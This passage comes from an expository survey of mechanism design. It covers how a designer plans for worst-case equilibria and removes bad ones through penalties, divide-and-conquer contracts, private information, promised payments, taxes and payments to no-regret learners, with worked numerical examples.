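Finding the worst near-equilibrium is awkward because the designer has to solve every follower's problem to check whether a profile qualifies. Li and colleagues replace the near-equilibrium condition with a penalty. An imaginary adversary picks the followers' actions to hurt the designer. It can pick any actions, but must pay the designer a fine of λ times a measure of how far those actions are from equilibrium.

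In continuous time, the adversary also states each follower's expected earnings. The fine then depends on how much the followers could gain at each moment by switching actions, and on how wrong the stated earnings are. Li and colleagues prove that the designer's value against this adversary rises to $V_0$ as λ grows, if payoffs are bounded and continuous and every policy has near-equilibria.

A stripped-down version of one of their examples shows how this works. Two followers each pick a number from 0 to 2, and both lose more the further apart their numbers are, so every matching pair is an equilibrium. The designer picks $a_0$ and receives

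$$a_0 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 - 2a_0a_1.$$

If both followers pick $a$, the designer gets $a_0 + 2a^2 - 2a_0a$, which is lowest when $a$ is half of $a_0$. The designer's best choice of $a_0$ is 1, which guarantees it 0.5. When the fine replaces the equilibrium condition, the designer's value is $0.5 - 1/(4 + 8\lambda)$, after correcting a small error in the published algebra. The value is 0.417 when $\lambda$ is 1, 0.488 when it is 10 and 0.499 when it is 100. The approximation never exceeds the true guarantee, because the adversary has more options than the followers do.

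The remaining problem is still hard, because the designer commits to its policy in advance and can't react to the adversary. Another of their examples amounts to two boats on a canal, one steered by the designer and the other by the adversary. Each can travel up to 1 km an hour for six hours. The designer loses the square of the distance between the boats at the end, and the adversary wants that distance to be large. If the designer has to fix its course in advance, it should aim for the 3 km mark. The adversary then finishes at 0 or 6 km, and the designer loses 9.

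Suppose the adversary has stayed at the start for four hours and the designer's boat has reached 2 km. If the designer could plan again, it would stop there, because the adversary can no longer get past 2 km and the designer would lose at most 4. The original plan is no longer the best one, so working back from the end gives the wrong answer. The standard equation for such contests lets both sides react continuously, and it gives a loss of 0 instead of 9.

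Li and colleagues get around this by treating the probability distribution over possible situations as the state of the game, and they use it to derive an equation for the designer's value. They describe this part as heuristic because it requires strong technical conditions that their designer's problem is unlikely to satisfy. An optimistic designer avoids most of the difficulty, because the imaginary player who picks the followers' actions then wants the same thing as the designer, and one decision-maker can choose everything.

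### Planning with a fixed tolerance

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games*, also have the designer plan for the worst ε-equilibrium, but they keep ε fixed and interpret it as the followers' bounded rationality. Their followers are an infinite population of identical players who act in discrete time. The model is meant for settings such as online advertising, where a platform may fix its auction design for weeks or months while advertisers keep bidding.

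The value the designer can count on for a given ε can jump when ε changes slightly. Suppose the designer in Zhang's three-action game cares about the players' average payoff. If ε is just below 1, the worst near-equilibrium has payoffs of (1, 2), so the designer can count on 1.5. If ε is exactly 1, an outcome in which both players get 0 is also a near-equilibrium, so the designer can count on only 0.

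Guo and colleagues show that small errors in the designer's model can also cause large losses. Suppose the designer plans for an ε of 0.1, and at some disastrous profile a follower could gain exactly 0.1 by deviating, so the profile is an ε-equilibrium. If the gain is 0.1001 in the designer's model, the designer will ignore the profile and may choose a policy that leads to it. The same mistake occurs if the gain is 0.100001 in a more accurate model, so the loss doesn't shrink with the error. They propose that the designer be more pessimistic and plan for a somewhat larger ε than it thinks the followers have.

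Li and colleagues don't need to know how large a gain the followers tend to ignore, since their value doesn't depend on ε, but their penalty method works only in the limit. A fixed ε seems better for a designer who has watched its followers long enough to know this.

### Divide and conquer

In many contracting problems, a designer that plans for the worst equilibrium does best with a policy that leaves the followers no bad equilibrium to play. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examined the case where a designer can't coordinate the followers on the equilibrium it prefers. The designer can then divide and conquer by making one follower an offer worth accepting whatever the others do, and using that follower's certain acceptance to get better terms from the next.

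The platform that charged one shop just under 4 and the other just under 10 was doing this. When the shops are identical, it doesn't matter which one gets the lower price. Now suppose one shop is larger. Joining alone is worth 4 to either, but the small shop gains more from the large shop's customers than the large shop gains from the small one's.

| | Large shop | Small shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of joining alone** | 4 | 4 |
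| **Value of joining if both join** | 7 | 13 |

An optimistic platform charges the large shop just under 7 and the small shop just under 13, and expects almost 20. But both shops staying out is also an equilibrium at these prices. A cautious platform charges the large shop just under 4, so that it joins whatever the small shop does. Knowing this, the small shop joins at any price below 13, and the platform is sure of almost 17. If the platform instead secured the small shop first, it would charge that shop just under 4 and the large shop just under 7, for a total of almost 11. So it should give the discount to the shop that gains less from the other's presence.

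The Pareto rule predicts that both shops will join at the optimistic prices, because both come out slightly ahead. The platform therefore earns 3 less by guaranteeing that they join than it would expect to earn under the rule. If the alternative is that neither shop joins, it should charge the optimistic prices only if it thinks the shops are more than 85% likely to join. For the two identical shops, where the guarantee reduces its earnings by 6, the threshold is 70%.

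Chan shows that this kind of contract can be optimal even if the designer doesn't expect the worst equilibrium. He considers games in which a single function, called a potential, summarises every follower's incentive to change its action, possibly with a different weight for each follower. The designer ranks the followers by weight and makes the safest offer to the one with the lowest weight. Under further conditions on how the followers' actions interact, these contracts are optimal for any designer at least as pessimistic as one who assumes that the followers maximise the potential. With two followers and two actions each, maximising the potential means playing the risk-dominant equilibrium.

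We can check this for the two shops. If they play the risk-dominant equilibrium, they will join at any prices where the product of their losses from leaving a joint membership is at least as large as the product of their losses from joining alone. Let the large shop pay $4 + x$ and the small one $4 + y$. The condition is

$$(3 - x)(9 - y) \ \ge\ xy, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 3x + y \ \le\ 9.$$

Since $y$ can't exceed 9, the platform collects the most when $x$ is 0 and $y$ is 9, which are the cautious prices. So a platform that expects risk dominance loses nothing by planning for the worst. Only a more optimistic forecast, such as the Pareto rule, could justify higher prices.

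The platform would give up almost nothing if each shop's price could depend on what the other did. It could charge either shop just under 4 for joining alone. If both joined, it could charge one just under 7 and the other just under 13. Each shop would then join whatever the other did, and the platform would collect almost 20. Chan excludes such contracts because many real designers can deal only with one party at a time. Where they are possible, a designer can cheaply remove a bad equilibrium by offering refunds to members whose partners don't join.

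Divide-and-conquer contracts can look very unfair. If the first shop gains 6.01 from the second's presence and the second gains 6 from the first's, the platform charges the first just under 10.01 and the second just under 4. Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003) likewise found that negligible differences between agents can lead to major differences in their rewards under the best scheme.

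The followers also have to see one another's offers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium if the offers are private and a follower who receives a surprising offer doesn't change its beliefs about the others' offers. The example suggests why. Once the small shop has agreed to pay 13, the platform can gain by privately raising the large shop's price from 4 to just under 7, which the large shop will pay if it expects the small shop to join. But if both shops know that the platform will do this, neither can be sure the other has an offer it is bound to accept.

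### Removing the bad equilibrium with information

A designer who can't pay the followers may still control what they learn. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) studies players who choose between a high and a low action, such as investing or not. Each player has more reason to choose the high action when others do. Such games always have a smallest equilibrium, in which players choose the high action only if they would do so in every equilibrium. The designer wants as much investment as possible but expects the players to reach the smallest equilibrium.

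In their main example, two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs 7 for firm 1 and 8 for firm 2. Each investor gets 3 back if the other firm invests too, and 9 more if conditions are good, which happens half the time. Only the designer knows the conditions.

An optimistic designer always tells firm 1 to invest, and tells firm 2 to invest whenever conditions are good and 80% of the time when they are bad. Both firms following this advice is an equilibrium, in which 1.9 firms invest on average. But neither firm ever investing is also an equilibrium, because firm 1 would lose 2.5 on average by investing alone and firm 2 would lose 3. The Pareto rule allows the equilibrium the designer prefers, because following the advice is worth 0.2 to firm 1 and nothing to firm 2, so the firms don't both prefer to stay out. A designer who trusts the rule would therefore expect 1.9 investors on average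 but might get none.

A cautious designer sends good news less often. Suppose it sends good news whenever conditions are good and half the time when they are bad. Conditions are then good two thirds of the time after good news, which leaves the firms with this game on average:

| | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 invests** | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

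If the designer announces the good news publicly, there is still an equilibrium in which both firms stay out. To eliminate it, the designer privately sends each firm a number. A firm that receives the number 1 is almost certain that conditions are good and invests whatever the other firm does. A firm with a higher number knows only that the other firm's number is one above or below its own. The designer gives firm 1 the lower number two thirds of the time.

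Suppose that a firm whose number is 5 expects the other to invest if the other's number is 4 but not if it is 6. Firm 1 then expects $\tfrac13 \times 2 - \tfrac23 \times 1 = 0$ from investing, and firm 2 expects $\tfrac23 \times 1 - \tfrac13 \times 2 = 0$. If the designer sends good news slightly less often when conditions are bad, both expected payoffs become positive. Each firm then invests at 2 because the other invests at 1, at 3 because the other invests at 2, and so on. Both firms invest after good news in every equilibrium, and the designer gets almost 1.5 investors on average, about 0.4 fewer than if it did not need to be certain.

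Morris and colleagues call the general condition sequential obedience. The designer must be able to put the players in some order, possibly at random, so that each wants to choose the high action even if only the players before it do. Morris and colleagues point out that divide and conquer works similarly, except that its order is fixed and known to everyone, while in their scheme no player knows its own place. The scheme requires players who can follow a long chain of reasoning about one another's messages, or have learned to behave as if they could, and who trust the designer to send the messages as promised.

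### Promises that nobody collects

The simplest way to remove a bad equilibrium is to promise a reward for leaving it. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied this in 2003 under the name k-implementation. Their mediator, like Zhang's, can only promise payments. The players believe its promises, which may total at most $k$, and the mediator uses them to make the action it wants from each player that player's best choice, whatever the others do. Monderer and Tennenholtz observed that the mediator may end up paying nothing if the actions it wants already form an equilibrium.

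In the stag hunt, a trader can remove the hare equilibrium by promising more than 3 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Both hunters then go after stag, so the trader owes nothing.

The same method can lead the hunters to the equilibrium they like less. Consider a trader with a fur workshop, who earns 10 if they hunt hare and 1 if they hunt stag, and who should expect only 1 under the Pareto rule. Suppose the trader promises 1.01 to a hunter who goes after hare while the other hunts stag. That hunter now gets 4.01, more than the 4 from joining the stag hunt, so hare is better whatever the other hunter does. Both hunt hare, nobody collects the 1.01, and the trader earns 10. This is more than the 8 that the rule predicts for the smokehouse, and the trader can expect it without relying on any selection rule.

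To keep such a promise, the trader has to see who hunted what, whereas Glover's employer couldn't see its managers' effort. Zhang adds that a mediator needs to have the money available even if it expects to keep it, since the promise works only if the players believe it.

The fur trader has also put the hunters in a prisoner's dilemma, and they may escape it if they meet again. Suppose they meet again with probability 0.6 after each hunt and agree to hunt stag until somebody defects, then hare for good. Keeping the agreement is worth 10 to each hunter, while a defector gets 4.01 at once and 4.5 later. The trader would have to promise more than 2.5 to break the agreement.

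### Zhang's game on a small budget

Leading players to an outcome that isn't yet an equilibrium costs more, because the mediator has to pay. Zhang asks how much a small budget can achieve in his three-action game. If both players take action 0, each gets 100. If only one does, that player gets 0 and the other gets 102. The equilibria are both players taking action 1, with payoffs (1, 2), and both taking action 2, with payoffs (3, 1).

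Zhang measures efficiency by dividing the average payoff at the best equilibrium by 100, the highest average payoff of any outcome. This measure excludes the mediator's payments.

| Mediator's budget | Promise | Best average at an equilibrium | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 1** | No promise helps | 2 | 2% |
| **At least 1 but below 4** | 1 to a player who gets 0 while the other gets 102 | 51 | 51% |
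| **4 or more** | 2 to each player if both get 100 | 100 | 100% |

With a budget of 1, the mediator can keep player 1 at action 0 when player 2 takes action 1. Player 1 would gain 1 by switching to action 1, and the payment cancels this gain. Keeping both players at 100 takes a budget of 4, because each could gain 2 by deviating.

The designer can take advantage of the jumps in its value that made the Pareto rule fragile in the previous section. Zhang advises finding them, since raising a budget from 0.99 to 1 achieves far more than raising it from 1 to 3.99. A mediator with several projects should prioritize those close to a jump. A government may even recover what it spends. If it taxes incomes at 5%, it collects 0.2 at the equilibrium with payoffs of (3, 1). If it spends 4 to keep both players at 100, it collects 10 and has 6 left, and each player ends up with 97.

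Zhang doesn't apply his Pareto test to these budgets, but we can do so for a budget of 1 and the promises in the table. The game then has four equilibria, with payoffs, including the payments, of (1, 102), (102, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 1). All four pass the ε-Pareto test for small ε because of ties: player 1 gains nothing from a move from (1, 2) to (1, 102), and player 2 gains nothing from a move from (3, 1) to (102, 1). Ordinary Pareto optimality keeps only (1, 102) and (102, 1). Under Zhang's rule, a designer who privately preferred the equilibrium worth (3, 1) could therefore still assume the players would choose it, although player 1 could gain 99 at another equilibrium without making player 2 worse off.

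The mediator can break these ties cheaply by promising 1.01 instead of 1. Player 1 then does better by leaving the equilibrium worth (1, 2) for action 0, and player 2 does better by leaving the one worth (3, 1) for action 0, so neither is an equilibrium any more. If the players choose single actions, the only equilibria left are the two in which one of them earns 102, so the worst equilibrium also has an average of 51.

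At a budget of 4, the promises in the table leave the equilibria worth (1, 2) and (3, 1) in place, so the 100% depends on the players choosing the best equilibrium. With 4.02, the mediator can guarantee it. It promises each player 2.01 if both get 100, and 3.01 to a player who gets 0 while the other gets 102. It will owe at most one of these sets of payments, so the budget covers them. These promises make action 0 each player's best choice whatever the other does. Zhang says that planning for the worst equilibrium is much more challenging in general, but in his example it costs only 0.02 more.

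### Taxes instead of gifts

A government can achieve the same with the players' own money. In Zhang's taxation version of the game, the government returns all the tax if both players earn 100. If one player earns 102 and the other nothing, it gives all the tax to the player who earned nothing. At the two original equilibria, it returns nothing.

Efficiency again rises from 2% to 51% and then to 100%, this time at tax rates of 1/103 and 1/51, or about 1% and 2%. At a rate of 2%, a player who defects from (100, 100) keeps 99.96 of the 102, less than the 100 from staying. Above 1/51, (100, 100) is the only equilibrium, so the government doesn't have to predict which equilibrium the players will choose.

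A tax can punish as well as reward, which makes it more powerful than gifts. But the government has to be able to collect it and know which incomes to reward. If a higher rate also made the players less productive, the government would want the lowest rate that works. In Zhang's example, the best rate is exactly 1/51. But at that rate the players are indifferent between staying at 100 each and defecting, so a cautious government would set it slightly higher.

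### Steering followers who learn

All these schemes require followers to understand the new game, but a designer can also pay followers who just adjust to experience. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Brian Hu Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2024) study players who repeat a game many times. They assume only that the players have no regret, meaning that over a long enough run each does almost as well on average as if it had always played its best single action.

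Such players may not find the equilibrium they all prefer. Zhang and colleagues show that in a version of the stag hunt, learners end up at the worse equilibrium from three of four starting points. They reach the better one only if they start close to it. A designer who wants to change this can observe each round and pay the players, but can't take money from them.

A fixed total budget is not enough. Suppose the hunters always go after hare, and the designer has a total of 100 to spend on drawing them to stag. A hunter who ignores the designer's offers misses out on at most 100 over the whole run. Over a million rounds, that is at most 0.0001 per round, so a hunter who never switches has almost no average regret.

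A total that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is enough, however, and the average payment per round then shrinks toward zero. The designer pays a small bonus for the action it wants and compensates players when others don't do their part. In the hunters' game, it could pay a small bonus for hunting stag, plus 3 to a stag hunter whose partner hunted hare. Stag is then always the better choice, and any hunter who keeps choosing hare builds up regret. As the hunters learn, the designer pays compensation less and less often, and if the game runs for more rounds, it can use a smaller bonus.

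Zhang and colleagues prove the following rates for a target equilibrium in single actions, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The last column omits constants and logarithmic factors that depend on the game, so it shows only how the requirements compare.

| Situation | Limit on the payment in any one round | Average payment and distance from the target | Rounds needed to bring both down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
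| **The designer sees each player's whole strategy** | Constant | $T^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 |
| **The same, but the designer has to find the best equilibrium as it goes** | Constant | $T^{-1/6}$ | 1 million |
| **The game has several moves and the designer sees only those made** | Grows as $T^{1/8}$ | $T^{-1/8}$ | 100 million |

When the designer sees only the players' moves, no constant limit on the payment per round is enough in general. In a game where each player moves once, the designer sees everything it needs, so the problem doesn't arise. If the target requires players to randomise, the designer also has to be able to send them advice.

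The designer can choose any such equilibrium as its target, including one that all the followers would like to leave. Whether it can hold them there depends on whether they behave like no-regret learners. Each learner compares its results only with what it could have earned by changing its own action, and doesn't look for changes the group could make together. Followers who talk to one another might turn down a bonus of 0.01 per round to keep an agreement worth 1 more to each of them, and the designer would then have to offer much more.
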